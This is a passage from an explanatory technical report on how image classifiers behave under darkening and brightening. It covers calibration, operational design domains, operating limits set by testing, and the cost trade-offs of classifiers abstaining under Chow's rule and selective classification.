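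Rashid and colleagues add an extra class for unfamiliar inputs and design its logit to outgrow the rest. Let g be the network's features, the numbers in the last layer before the logits. An ordinary logit is w·g + b, where w holds the class's weights and b is its bias term. The extra class uses w·g² + b, with every feature squared and every weight positive. Far along a ray, the features grow in proportion to a, so the ordinary logits grow like a and the extra one like a². With a single feature of 100, a weight of 1 and a bias of zero, the ordinary logit is 100 and the extra one is 10,000. They prove that the probability of an original class then cannot approach one, and that ReLU networks assign almost all sufficiently distant inputs to the extra class.

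The squared features let the extra class catch very distant inputs without training on examples of them, but it still has to learn to catch nearer ones from collected pictures. The proof does not cover dark images, because as a picture dims, its features settle at fixed values and so does the extra logit, which may or may not be the largest.

### Why unfamiliar images often lower confidence

Even with standard training, average confidence in the CIFAR-10 test fell from 0.949 on familiar pictures to between 0.74 and 0.83 on noise and unfamiliar photographs. Such drops are common, so confidence is a useful but incomplete warning signal.

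Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* that networks' outputs tended to approach a constant as inputs became less like the training data. This held across eight datasets. The constant was often close to the best prediction possible without seeing the input. For a classifier, that prediction is the frequency of each class in the training labels. With ten equally common classes, it is 0.1 for each, so confidence falls as the outputs approach it.

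Kang and colleagues trace this to the size of the features. The weights in a trained layer respond strongly to a limited set of patterns, the ones that training images tend to produce. An unfamiliar image matches those patterns less well, so the weighted sums are smaller. This reduction accumulates from layer to layer until most of the output is determined by the bias terms, which approximate the class frequencies after training.

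Bias terms can make a network cautious or overconfident, depending on their values. The constants (0, 0, 3) in the worked example give the third class a probability of 0.91, which would suit a training set with 91 per cent of its pictures in that class. Balanced training data should make the constants more equal. The preferences that Geng and colleagues found on black pictures show that this can't be relied on, perhaps because a black picture does not always produce small features. Subtracting the training mean turns it into a strong input signal.

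Kang and colleagues also report exceptions. Digits deliberately altered to mislead a classifier produced larger features than the originals. When photographs of faces contained random speckles, a network that estimates age from them moved away from the constant and predicted higher ages. Kang and colleagues suggest that the network had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles. A disturbance that looks like evidence for one of the answers can raise confidence in that answer. The "plane" answers in the brightening test may have the same cause.

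### Whether confidence matches accuracy

Researchers call a network calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that 80 per cent of the answers it gives with confidence 0.8 are correct. If accuracy falls from 90 to 40 per cent while average confidence falls from 0.9 to 0.8, confidence has fallen, as it should, but it is still badly misleading.

The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts the answers into groups, or bins, of similar confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, weighting each bin by its size:

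ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b and N is the total. Suppose a network gives 60 answers with confidence 0.9, of which 45 are right, and 40 answers with confidence 0.6, of which 24 are right. The first bin has an accuracy of 0.75 and a gap of 0.15, and the second has no gap, so the ECE is 0.6 × 0.15 = 0.09. A network can have a low ECE even if its confidence does not separate right answers from wrong ones. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, note that if a network reported the overall class frequencies for every image, its predictions would be perfectly calibrated but would not distinguish one image from another.

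The simplest correction, temperature scaling, divides all the logits by a number T, which developers choose using labelled pictures from the training distribution. A T above 1 lowers confidence but never changes the chosen class. In the worked example, T = 2 gives a confidence of 0.55 in the correct answer at full brightness and 0.62 in the wrong answer at quarter brightness, so the network is still more confident in the wrong answer. *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (2026), a study of confidence on degraded pictures, makes the general point that temperature scaling cannot add information about errors that is missing from the probabilities.

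Ovadia and colleagues ran an early large test of calibration under shift. They applied sixteen kinds of damage, each at five strengths, to CIFAR-10 and ImageNet images, and found that accuracy and calibration both tended to worsen as the damage grew. On CIFAR-10, the median expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.127 for a standard network, 0.049 with temperature scaling and 0.037 for an ensemble, which averages the probabilities of ten separately trained networks. In the worst quarter of the tests, the ECE was at least 0.288 for the standard network, 0.180 with temperature scaling and 0.110 for the ensemble. Temperature scaling worked well for mild damage but lost much of its benefit when the damage was severe.

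### Calibration in current models

Some newer networks are underconfident on ordinary images. Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, found this on ImageNet for ConvNeXt, EVA and BEiT, three designs that learn from very large image collections. ConvNeXt was right 86.2 per cent of the time but had an ECE of 0.094. As image damage increased, both accuracy and ECE fell. Confidence rose relative to accuracy, as it does in older networks, but here the rise offset part of the initial underconfidence.

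Correcting the underconfidence beforehand removed this margin. For EVA, temperature scaling increased the ECE by 0.018 at the fourth of five damage levels and by 0.034 at the fifth. The advantage also disappeared when Hekler and colleagues retrained such networks on photographs of skin lesions, and calibration again worsened as errors increased. They attribute the ImageNet result to training on vast amounts of similar data rather than to the networks' design.

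In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) tested 420 networks on eight tasks with naturally occurring shifts, such as a change of medical scanner. Networks adapted from large pretrained models were consistently better calibrated than networks trained from scratch, and ensembles of the adapted networks were the best calibrated. Improving calibration on shifted images often made it worse on familiar ones.

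Results are much worse when satellite images are severely damaged. *Beyond Accuracy* (Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026) tested sixteen image encoders, including DINOv3 models, training only a final classification layer on top of each. On clean images, average accuracy was 84 per cent and the ECE was mostly about 0.04. With simulated photon and read noise at the third of five levels, average accuracy fell to 15 per cent, and seven of the sixteen encoders had an ECE above 0.6. The worst reached 0.83, a gap of 83 percentage points between confidence and accuracy. Almost all the calibration error was overconfidence.

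Neither temperature scaling nor ensembles fixed this. The ensembles averaged five final layers on the same encoder, so every member received the same distorted features. This may be why they helped less than the separate networks Ovadia and colleagues used. A more complex final layer, based on a Gaussian process, roughly halved the ECE under severe simulated cloud but tripled it on clean images.

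Lehmann and colleagues also offer a hypothesis to explain the overconfidence. Training that teaches an encoder to ignore disturbances may keep its features, and so its confidence, steady after the useful information has gone. Their evidence is a correlation. Damage to a picture changed the features less in encoders trained on satellite or aerial images than in those trained on ordinary photographs, and confidence hardly responded to the changes that did occur. For the satellite and aerial encoders, about 14 per cent of test pictures combined a large change in features, a confidence above 0.9 and a wrong answer, against 6 per cent for the others.

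There is less evidence on brightness alone, but it is more reassuring for moderate changes. *All Models Are Miscalibrated, But Some Less So* (2025) varied the brightness of 1,000 ImageNet pictures from 50 per cent below normal to 50 per cent above, which is a mild test. One measure of calibration barely changed for either a ResNet or a vision transformer, while a second, which also reacts to changes in the mix of inputs, changed a lot.

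## How are the operating limits of a vision system set?

Engineers set operating limits by listing the conditions a system will meet, measuring its performance across them and deciding what level of performance they require. They cannot reliably set these limits from the network's own confidence scores, which can be high when its answers are wrong. Limits set by testing are imperfect too, since a network makes some errors inside them and classifies many images correctly outside them.

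### Rated conditions

Manufacturers rate ordinary components in a similar way. A chip maker might rate a processor for temperatures from 0 to 70 °C. The processor may well run at 75 °C, but the maker doesn't guarantee it, so anyone who needs it to work at that temperature must test it or buy a different part.

Sun and Lampert apply this idea to image classifiers. A network is operating "within-specs" when it receives the kind of images its developers expected and tested, and "out-of-specs" when the images no longer match, perhaps because the surroundings have changed, a user has made a mistake or somebody has tampered with the camera. The usual performance guarantees then no longer hold, and accuracy often drops, though not necessarily.

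This kind of specification does not have to include numbers. In Sun and Lampert's procedure, an expert installs the system, makes sure that conditions are suitable and records how the network responds to a set of reference images. Those responses define normal operation. The method is easy to apply, but a buyer could not tell from it whether the system works at dusk.

An operational design domain (ODD) is a written description of the conditions a system is designed for. J3016, a standard from the engineering body SAE International, defines it as the operating conditions in which a driving system is "specifically designed to function", including restrictions on surroundings, place, time of day, road type and traffic. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* quotes a very similar definition from EASA, the European Union's aviation regulator, but EASA's applies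 to an "AI/ML constituent", meaning one machine-learning part of a larger system. A car's ODD can therefore include night when its camera network's ODD does not, because a car with radar may be designed for darkness even if the network is unreliable there.

The conditions in which a system will be used may not match its operational design domain (ODD). In its standard 34503, the international standards body ISO (2023) calls these real conditions the target operational domain. If a taxi designed for daylight serves a city with early winter sunsets, its target domain includes darkness, which is outside its ODD, so the developers need a fallback for nightfall. ISO also asks for an objectively defined ODD boundary and for tests both inside and outside it.

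### How standards describe light

The British Standards Institution published a list of conditions for writing an ODD, BSI's *Operational Design Domain (ODD) taxonomy for an automated driving system (ADS)* (2020). It describes illumination as follows, using lux, a measure of the light falling on a surface:

| Condition | Description |
|---|---|
| Day | More than 2,000 lux, with the sun's height in degrees and its position (in front, behind, left or right) |
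| Low ambient light | Between 1 and 2,000 lux |
| Night | Less than 1 lux |
| Cloud | Clear, partly cloudy or overcast |
| Artificial light | For example, street lights or oncoming headlights |

Fog has a separate measure, the meteorological optical range, which is the distance over which the air reduces a beam of light to 5 per cent of its original strength. If the range is 100 metres, about 22 per cent of the beam remains after 50 metres.

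ASAM, which develops standards for vehicle simulation, explains that ISO 34503 builds on this taxonomy. BSI withdrew the 2020 document in March 2025 and replaced it with a guide to the ISO standard.

The category for low ambient light runs from 2,000 lux down to 1 lux, a range of eleven photographic stops, each of which halves the light. Some models did no better than guessing on the darkest pictures in DarkQA, which had lost nine stops. Those stops are counted from well-lit indoor pictures, so they can't be converted to lux, but a network could plainly work at one end of this category and fail at the other. Open Simulation Interface's *OSI KPIs definitions* has a finer scale, which puts the minimum lighting for quiet local roads at 1 to 3 lux and for major roads with many pedestrians at 10 to 20 lux. Its next level, 20 to 400 lux, extends to the light at sunrise and sunset.

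A lux limit is also hard to apply on a real road. *Tagging Real-World Scenarios for the Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) rejects lux in favour of descriptions such as time of day and the presence of street lighting, because earlier measurements at an ordinary lit junction had varied so much at night that no average was meaningful. A limit could instead use the position of the sun. The survey *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes* (2025) describes a set of 35,000 images sorted into daytime, three stages of twilight and night. A car can calculate the sun's height from its location and the time, without a light sensor, but the result takes no account of clouds or street lamps.

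Under BSI's rules, a developer who names a general condition must satisfy everything listed beneath it, so "day" includes even a low sun shining into the lens. *Methodology for Test Case Allocation based on a Formalized ODD* (2025) describes a truck that reverses autonomously to a loading dock while a fixed camera checks for people behind it. The system was for daytime use only, but glare interfered with detection because the camera could not turn away from the sun. The ODD therefore had to include the sun's position. A minimum light level would not have helped, since the problem was too much light from one direction.

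A written ODD can also leave lighting unrestricted. One of BSI's examples, from a trial of automated vehicles in London's Olympic Park, allows rain of up to 10 millimetres an hour and wind of up to 15 metres a second, but permits day, night, cloud and artificial light with no numerical limit.

### Light in the world and brightness in the image

Operating limits can be set on conditions in front of the camera, such as light level in lux, sun angle and fog, or on properties of the image the network receives, such as mean brightness and contrast. A limit on one does not guarantee anything about the other, mainly because cameras adjust automatically to the light.

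Suppose a camera on a moving car photographs a street at 2,000 lux with an exposure of 1/500 of a second, and a typical pixel collects 10,000 photons. At 20 lux there is a hundredth of the light. The camera compensates by exposing for ten times as long and amplifying the signal ten times:

| | 2,000 lux | 20 lux |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 1/500 second | 1/50 second |
| Amplification | 1 | 10 |
| Photons per pixel | 10,000 | 1,000 |
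| Mean brightness of the image | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Signal-to-noise ratio (photon noise only) | 100 | 32 |
| Distance travelled at 15 metres a second | 3 cm | 30 cm |

Both images are equally bright, so a limit on mean brightness would accept both, even though the second is three times as noisy and nearby objects in it may be badly blurred. The limit could also wrongly reject an image taken in excellent light, such as a dark image of a black lorry that fills the view at midday.

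Different cameras can also turn the same light into very different images. *E-VLA* (2026), a study of robots working in the dark, used light levels of 20 to 75 lux in its main experiments. That is more than the minimum for a busy main road at night, but most pixels in the robot's images had values below 20 out of 255, and objects were barely visible. The study therefore described its test conditions by pixel values as well as lux.

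Developers can write an ODD at either level, and *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* warns that the two sets of boundaries do not always match. Its example is a network that finds runways for landing aircraft. The ODD requires clear daylight, but the training images had no record of weather or lighting, so the experiment could check only the aircraft's position and angle. On those two measures alone, about a third of the images fell outside the ODD.

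Limits on outside conditions help with planning, because an operator can look up the sunset time and the weather forecast before sending a vehicle out. Once the vehicle is running, a runtime monitor can use limits on the image to check each picture as it arrives. A camera that works after dark needs both kinds of limit. Limits on exposure time and amplification would be sensible additions, since these settings show how much the camera compensated for low light.

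### Reading a limit from a test curve

Once developers have chosen a condition to limit, they still need a number. They can vary the condition in steps, measure accuracy at each step and stop where it falls below the requirement. If A(b) is the accuracy at brightness factor b and r is the required accuracy, then:

limit = the largest tested b for which A(b) and the accuracy at every milder tested factor are at least r

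ResNet-34's accuracy on the brightened CIFAR-10 pictures (0.937, 0.804, 0.552 and 0.379 at factors 1 to 4) gives a limit that depends heavily on the requirement:

| Required accuracy | Highest tested factor allowed |
|---|---|
| 0.95 | None |
| 0.90 | 1 |
| 0.80 | 2 |
| 0.50 | 3 |

For a requirement of 0.90, a straight line between the first two results suggests a limit near factor 1.3, but only a test at that factor could confirm it.

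The measured accuracy exceeds the requirement of 0.80 by only 0.004. If the measurement used all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test pictures, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 0.796 to 0.812, so the true accuracy could be slightly below the requirement. Ruling that out at the same confidence level and measured accuracy would take nearly 38,000 pictures. A cautious engineer would choose a lower factor to leave a margin.

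An operating limit also applies only to the network it was measured on. In *Estimating the Brittleness of AI*, Lohn (2020) darkened and brightened 1,000 ImageNet pictures in ten steps and tested five networks on them. The networks differed in how much accuracy they lost and in the shape of the curve of accuracy against brightness. InceptionV3 did poorly, while Xception, a closely related design, behaved more like ResNet-50. A developer who replaces the network therefore has to measure the curve again, even if the camera and the road stay the same.

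Accuracy alone may be too crude a requirement, because some errors matter more than others. *When and How Severely* (2026) proposes limits for AI models that drive cars. For each driving situation, it increases a disturbance until the error in the planned path exceeds a 15 per cent budget. Overtaking and stopping at a signal had the same limit, but errors at signals were more often severe. The proposed operational design domain (ODD) entry therefore records both the disturbance limit and the rate of severe errors for each situation, so that designers can plan a stronger response where errors are more dangerous.

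Some failures depend on a combination of conditions. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) grouped an object detector's test results by weather, type of road, time of day and visibility, then wrote an operational design domain (ODD) from the groups in which the detector was reliable. The ODD included night driving, except on city streets on clear nights within a particular range of visibility. A single minimum light level would have either excluded all night driving or allowed the unreliable cases.

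### Model scope

All these limits stand in for something developers cannot observe directly, which is whether the network will get a particular image right. Guérin and colleagues write a model's scope, the set of inputs it answers correctly, as:

D_f = {x ∈ X : f(x) = Ω(x)}

Here X is the set of all possible inputs for the task, f(x) is the network's answer and Ω(x) is the true answer. An ideal monitor would accept the inputs in D_f and reject the rest. Another network f′ will usually have a different scope, so it would need a different ideal monitor.

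Nobody can apply this definition to a new image during use, because it requires the true answer. Developers can apply it only to labelled test images, where accuracy is the share of images inside the scope. If the limit for ResNet-34 were set at factor 2, about one in five answers at the boundary would be wrong, and the limit would exclude factor-3 images even though more than half of them are inside the network's scope.

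An ODD has the same weakness. Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* that an image can lie well inside the ODD while the network fails to pick out the runway features it needs. They call such an image "out-of-model-scope", a slightly different use of the term, because they test what the network has detected in the image, not whether its final answer is correct.

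### Whether a gradual change has a boundary

Guérin and colleagues consider "out of distribution" too vague a target for safety work because brightness increases smoothly, with no clear point where the distribution ends. Using accuracy to set that boundary requires someone to decide how large a drop in accuracy matters.

Geometry does not supply a boundary between familiar and unfamiliar images either. One definition would count an image as familiar if its pixels are a weighted average of those in training images. Guérin and colleagues cite a 2021 result by Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun that in spaces with as many dimensions as images have, new pictures almost never meet this definition. Even ordinary test pictures fail it, so only the training images themselves would be certain to be in distribution.

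People can't settle the matter by looking at the images either. One research group asked two people to mark which images were out of distribution for ImageNet and kept those on which they agreed. Guérin and colleagues object that images people find strange are not necessarily difficult for a network, and that leaving out the disputed images avoids the hard part of the problem.

The argument about the concept is convincing, but people can still set a limit. Twilight fades gradually into night, yet BSI defines night as less than 1 lux. Such a convention is useful if people can measure the condition and test the system on both sides of the limit. Guérin and colleagues themselves offer a definition like this, in which a set of images is out of distribution if the network's accuracy on it falls below a threshold the user chooses.

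As they note, this definition depends on the network and applies to a set of images, never to a single one. It also depends on how somebody puts the set together. Suppose 90 per cent of the images are at factor 1 and 10 per cent are at factor 3. ResNet-34's overall accuracy would be:

0.9 × 0.937 + 0.1 × 0.552 = 0.8985

The average for the mixed set easily meets a requirement of 0.80, although the network gets nearly half of the overbright images wrong. Developers should therefore test each brightness level separately, especially those near the limit, and not rely on such an average.

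### Errors inside the limits

Lohn doubts both parts of the common claim that neural networks are brittle, meaning that they work well within some bounds and break easily outside them. Networks may fail too often in ordinary conditions, in which case staying within the bounds would not make them safe. Their accuracy may also decline gradually, which would leave no natural place to set the limit.

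Lohn supports the first doubt by comparing image classifiers with safety standards. A network that processes ten images a second gives 36,000 answers an hour. The least demanding aviation level in Lohn's comparison allows roughly one failure in 1,000 hours. If every wrong answer counted as a failure, the network could make one error in 36 million images, an accuracy of about 99.999997 per cent. The car industry's least demanding level allows one failure in a million hours. The best ImageNet classifiers in 2020 had accuracies between 85 and 90 per cent, and the ConvNeXt network that Hekler and colleagues tested later had a similar accuracy.

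The comparison is deliberately rough and makes networks look worse than they are, because ImageNet has a thousand classes, many of them easy to confuse, and misreading one video frame does not necessarily make a car crash. Lohn accepts that engineers can build a reliable system from less reliable parts if those parts fail independently. That condition is hard to meet with a single camera, because consecutive images of a dark street are all dark, and a network that misses a pedestrian in one image is likely to miss the same pedestrian in the next.

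Lohn tested ten kinds of image damage, including darkening and brightening, and found that accuracy generally declined gradually over several steps. It fell faster for some kinds of damage than for others.

Lohn suggests several grades, from "in-distribution" to "very far" outside the distribution, instead of one boundary. Certifiers would estimate how often a system will encounter each grade and set a required performance for it. This fits gradual changes better than a single cut-off, but it requires forecasting how often rare conditions will occur, which is difficult for a system that has not yet been used.

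Restricting the operating conditions reduces risk, and Lohn gives the example of keeping self-driving cars in sunny, dry places. How much it helps depends on where the errors occur. In the mixed set above, ResNet-34 would make about 10.2 errors per 100 images, 4.5 on overbright images and 5.7 on images of normal brightness. Excluding every overbright image would therefore leave more than half of the errors.

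## When is refusing better than answering?

Refusing is better when the expected harm from the network's answer is greater than the harm from doing without it. The point at which refusing becomes better depends on how much harm a wrong answer does and on what happens to the images the system declines.

### Chow's rule

Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, described the best rule for a recognition system that is allowed to refuse. A later paper, *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, sets out the model behind this rule, in which wrong answers and refusals have separate penalties and the aim is to minimize the average penalty.

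Let a wrong answer cost 1, a refusal cost c and a right answer cost nothing. Only the ratio matters, so if a misrouted parcel costs £20 to put right and a clerk's check costs £2, then c = 0.1. If e is the probability that the network's answer to a particular image is wrong, then:

expected cost of answering = e × 1 + (1 − e) × 0 = e

cost of refusing = c

The system should therefore refuse when e is greater than c. This rule minimizes the expected loss on each image, so it also minimizes the average loss.

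ResNet-34's results on the brightened CIFAR-10 pictures show how the rule sets an operating limit. The accuracies that Guérin and colleagues measured correspond to error rates of 0.063, 0.196, 0.448 and 0.621 at brightness factors 1 to 4. Suppose that each factor is equally common and that the system knows the factor but nothing else about the picture:

| Brightness factor | Cost of answering | Choice if c = 0.3 | Cost | Choice if c = 0.1 | Cost |
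|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.063 | Answer | 0.063 | Answer | 0.063 |
| 2 | 0.196 | Answer | 0.196 | Refuse | 0.100 |
| 3 | 0.448 | Refuse | 0.300 | Refuse | 0.100 |
| 4 | 0.621 | Refuse | 0.300 | Refuse | 0.100 |
| Average | 0.332 | | 0.215 | | 0.091 |

With c = 0.3, the average penalty per picture is 0.332 if the system always answers, 0.300 if it always refuses, and 0.215 if it refuses only at the two brightest levels. Under the last policy, the system refuses 50 of every 100 pictures. The network would have got about 27 of those wrong and 23 right.

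With a refusal penalty of c = 0.1, the limit moves down from factor 2 to factor 1, although the network is the same. The average penalty is 0.091, barely less than the 0.100 for refusing everything, so using the network gains little. Choosing case by case helps only when c lies between the lowest and highest error probabilities, 0.063 and 0.621. Below that range the system should always refuse, and above it the system should always answer.

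If a classifier of cats and dogs is shown an image from a new class, such as a frog, any answer it gives will be wrong, so the probability of error, e, is 1. Refusing is then better whenever it does less harm than an error. For a dark picture of a cat, e could have almost any value.

The obvious estimate of e for a new image, one minus the network's confidence, can be badly wrong. In the earlier dimming example, Chow's rule with c = 0.2 would reject the right answer, which had a confidence of 0.71, and accept the wrong one, which had 0.83. *Multiple Reject Thresholds*, a paper on classifying satellite and aerial images, shows that the rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class.

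### Setting an error rate instead of a cost

The value of c is often hard to quantify. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, give the example of an autopilot, where it is hard to say how many needless disengagements are as bad as one error. Their method instead lets the developer choose an acceptable error rate, then tries to answer as many inputs as possible without exceeding it.

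Their framework, selective classification, pairs a classifier f with a selection function g. The system gives the answer f(x) when g(x) = 1 and says "don't know" when g(x) = 0. Usually g(x) is 1 if the confidence is above some threshold. Two numbers describe the result. Coverage is the share of inputs that the system answers, and selective risk is the error rate among those answers:

selective risk = (share of all inputs answered wrongly) / coverage

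Lowering the threshold raises coverage and usually raises selective risk too. A graph of one against the other is called a risk–coverage curve. The brightness example gives four points on such a curve:

| Brightness factors answered | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 6.3% |
| 1 and 2 | 50% | 13.0% |
| 1 to 3 | 75% | 23.6% |
| 1 to 4 | 100% | 33.2% |

A developer who could accept 15 per cent of answers being wrong would choose the second row.

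Choosing a threshold directly from a measured curve is risky, because the threshold that looks best on a small sample may do so by chance. Zhou and Wang (2026) tested this on simulated data in *False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification*. They chose the loosest threshold that kept the error rate on 200 labelled examples at or below 5 per cent. On new data from the same source, the error rate exceeded 5 per cent in 49 to 73 per cent of trials, depending on how common errors were overall.

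#### How a threshold gets a guarantee

Geifman and El-Yaniv avoid this by requiring a safety margin. They take labelled calibration images that the network did not train on, rank them by confidence and try a threshold. If the network makes k errors on the n images above the threshold, they calculate an upper bound b on the true error rate by solving:

Σ (from j = 0 to k) C(n, j) × bʲ × (1 − b)ⁿ⁻ʲ = δ

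The left side is the probability of seeing k errors or fewer if the true error rate were b, and C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j images from n. With no errors on 100 images and δ = 0.05, the equation becomes (1 − b)¹⁰⁰ = 0.05, so b is about 0.03. Zero errors on 100 images therefore supports only the claim that the error rate is below about 3 per cent.

If b is below the target, the algorithm tries a looser threshold; otherwise, it tries a stricter one. It halves the search range each time. Each attempt could go wrong by chance, so the algorithm divides the permitted failure probability δ equally among the attempts.

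Geifman and El-Yaniv tried this on a CIFAR-10 network that was wrong about 6.5 per cent of the time when it answered everything. They used about 5,000 pictures for calibration and a similar number for testing, and set δ to 0.001:

| Target error rate | Coverage on test pictures | Error rate on answered pictures |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 78.6% | 0.92% |
| 2% | 84.7% | 1.49% |
| 5% | 96.0% | 4.86% |

Refusing about a fifth of the pictures removed most of the errors.

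Calibration works with fewer labels, but the system then has to refuse more. *ShiftGuard* (Gogulapati, 2026) calibrated a ResNet-18 on 1,000 CIFAR-10 pictures, aiming for an error rate of at most 5 per cent among the pictures it answered, with 95 per cent confidence. At the chosen confidence threshold, the system answered 845 of the pictures and got 15 wrong, an error rate of 1.8 per cent. The upper bound on that rate was 4.04 per cent, partly because the method had to allow for 315 combinations of score, threshold and calibration size. On 10,000 test pictures, the system answered 84.8 per cent and got 2.06 per cent of those wrong. With 250 calibration pictures, it could answer only 70.8 per cent of the test pictures. These figures come from a single training run on clean pictures.

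### Why the guarantee can lapse

Both methods assume that the calibration images and later images are independent draws from the same distribution. The threshold is fixed, and the procedure does not check this assumption once the system is in use.

The guarantee can fail even if confidence separates right answers from wrong ones as well as before. Suppose a threshold accepts 90 per cent of ResNet-34's right answers and 20 per cent of its wrong ones at every brightness. At factor 1, where 6.3 per cent of all answers are wrong, the selective risk is:

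(0.2 × 0.063) / (0.2 × 0.063 + 0.9 × 0.937) = 1.5 per cent

At factor 3, where 44.8 per cent of answers are wrong, the same calculation gives 15.3 per cent. The threshold still rejects four out of five errors, but there are far more errors, so more of them get through.

Patel and Jung (2026), in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, found much the same in a system that detects cars using LiDAR, a sensor that maps its surroundings with laser pulses. They chose an uncertainty threshold in clear weather so that on average no more than 10 per cent of the accepted detections in each frame would be wrong. On test data the figure was about 9 per cent in clear weather and 17 per cent in rain. The uncertainty score separated right detections from wrong ones at least as well in rain, but wrong detections were more common and were spread differently across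 the frames. The rain recordings also came from different places with different traffic, so rain may not be the only cause. Because neighbouring frames show nearly the same scene, Patel and Jung also counted whole recordings instead of frames, but they had too few to show that the limit had been exceeded.

A network's confidence can also become worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. In *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, Rabanser and Papernot (2025) compared networks with an ideal system that refuses every wrong answer before refusing any right one. The networks fell further behind this ideal as damage to CIFAR-10 images increased, and a network that detects cancer fell behind on images from a new hospital.

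A guarantee also describes an average, so a system can meet it and still handle one kind of input badly. In one test, Zhou and Wang used a detector of AI-generated images with a threshold meant to keep the error rate within 20 per cent. Fakes made up at most 2 per cent of the images it accepted as real for the two easiest image generators, but between 23 and 30 per cent for two of the hardest. In simulated data, guaranteed thresholds broke their limit in at most 1 per cent of trials when the test data came from the same groups as the calibration data. When the groups were new, the thresholds broke their limit in 9 to 30 per cent of trials, although the method was supposed to allow this in no more than 10 per cent.

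Zhou and Wang could bring the failures back within that allowance by using the threshold for the hardest calibration group. But at one setting this cut coverage from 62 to 2 per cent, and the result still isn't guaranteed for unseen groups.

Developers can sometimes repair a guarantee by giving more weight to calibration examples that resemble the new conditions. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) shows how this works when the size of the shift is known, and notes that large weights may require larger calibration samples. Reweighting cannot repair the guarantee for dark images if the calibration set contains none.

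Reweighting can also make a system refuse far more often. Priye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Available Guardrails*, studied programs that sort users' written requests. When 30 per cent of requests were of a kind the program could not handle, only 75.3 per cent of its accepted answers were right. Exact reweighting raised this to 93.5 per cent, but the program then answered only 45.5 per cent of requests.

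### Minivans at an unfamiliar roadside

Even without a guarantee, a system can offer some protection by refusing more often when conditions change. In *An Open-Source Two-Stage Computer Vision Pipeline for Fine-Grained Vehicle Classification*, Padmanaban and Feng (2026) described a system that sorts vehicles overtaking cyclists into six body types. It labels a vehicle "unknown" when its confidence is below 0.60. They tested it on footage from a street in Ann Arbor, Michigan, and then, without retraining it or changing the threshold, on footage from a bicycle ridden elsewhere.

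The share of minivans labelled "unknown" rose from 2.4 to 25.0 per cent. Padmanaban and Feng take this as a sign that the system was reporting real uncertainty instead of making silent mistakes. But their counts show that it also made more mistakes:

| | Ann Arbor | Unfamiliar sites |
|---|---|---|
| Minivans | 126 | 16 |
| Refused | 3 (2.4%) | 4 (25.0%) |
| Answered wrongly | 8 (6.3%) | 3 (18.8%) |
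| Selective risk, minivans | 6.5% | 25.0% |
| All vehicles | 3,805 | 311 |
| Coverage, all vehicles | 96.9% | 94.2% |
| Selective risk, all vehicles | 3.1% | 5.8% |

Refusing therefore prevented some of the extra errors at the new sites, but not all. With only 16 minivans at those sites, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the refusal rate runs from about 7 to 52 per cent. Refusals and wrong answers both probably increased, but the size of each increase is very uncertain. The training pictures also included 1,918 from the Ann Arbor footage, which may have made the first test easier.

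Refusing works well in a traffic survey because an "unknown" only leaves a gap in the data, which a person can fill later by looking at the video.

### When refusing costs too much

In many other systems the fallback is expensive, and refusing too often can make a system useless. Patel and Jung also tried a much stricter limit, which allowed an average of at most 1 per cent of accepted detections to be wrong. The thresholds that still met this limit after conditions changed kept at most 29 per cent of the correct detections.

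Chow's rule already includes this loss in c, so the loss is a reason to set the threshold carefully rather than to answer everything. Developers can check a threshold by having people label a sample of the refused images. Refusing a set of images is better than answering them all if the network would have got more than a fraction c of them wrong. In the brightness example, c was 0.3 and the network would have got 53 per cent of the refused images wrong, so refusing was better.

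The sample should concentrate on images that the system only just refused, because very bright images can hide needless refusals in the overall error rate. If the system also refused images at brightness factor 2, the network would still have got 42 per cent of all refused images wrong, well above 30 per cent. But the average penalty would rise from 0.215 to 0.241, because the refusals at factor 2 would be needless.

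A harder objection is that some systems have no safe fallback. In Patel and Jung's system, rejecting a correct detection means that the route-planning software receives no information about that vehicle. This is worse than an output of "don't know", because the planner may treat the space as empty. A refusal should at least signal to the rest of the system that something may be there. Even then, if every available fallback is as bad as a wrong answer, c is at least 1, so Chow's rule never refuses and even a poor guess is the best option.

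The consequences of refusing also depend on timing, and refusal works best while an easy fallback is still available. A self-driving taxi that is not designed for darkness can decline a trip before sunset with little disruption, but handing over control or stopping in fast traffic has its own dangers.

### When people stop paying attention

Frequent refusals may also teach people to ignore them, much as hospital staff can stop responding to alarms that are usually false. Suppose each refusal interrupts a reviewer at a cost of t, and a reviewer who looks properly is wrong with probability h. If the reviewer approves the network's suggestion without looking in a fraction a of cases, then:

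cost of refusing = t + a × e + (1 − a) × h

Refusing is worthwhile when this is less than e, which simplifies to:

e > h + t / (1 − a)

With t = 0.1 and h = 0.05, refusing is worthwhile with a careful reviewer whenever e is above 0.15. If the reviewer approves half the suggestions without looking, e must be above 0.25. If the reviewer approves nine out of ten without looking, e must be above 1.05, which is impossible, so refusing is never worthwhile.

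A threshold that sends reviewers more cases than they can read may therefore do more harm than a looser one. The practical answer is to limit refusals to the number that reviewers can examine properly, starting with the images the system is most likely to get wrong, and to test occasionally whether reviewers still catch errors. Geifman and El-Yaniv, Gogulapati, and Padmanaban and Feng all tested their systems on stored images or video with nobody handling the refusals, so they did not measure how quickly reviewers' attention fades.

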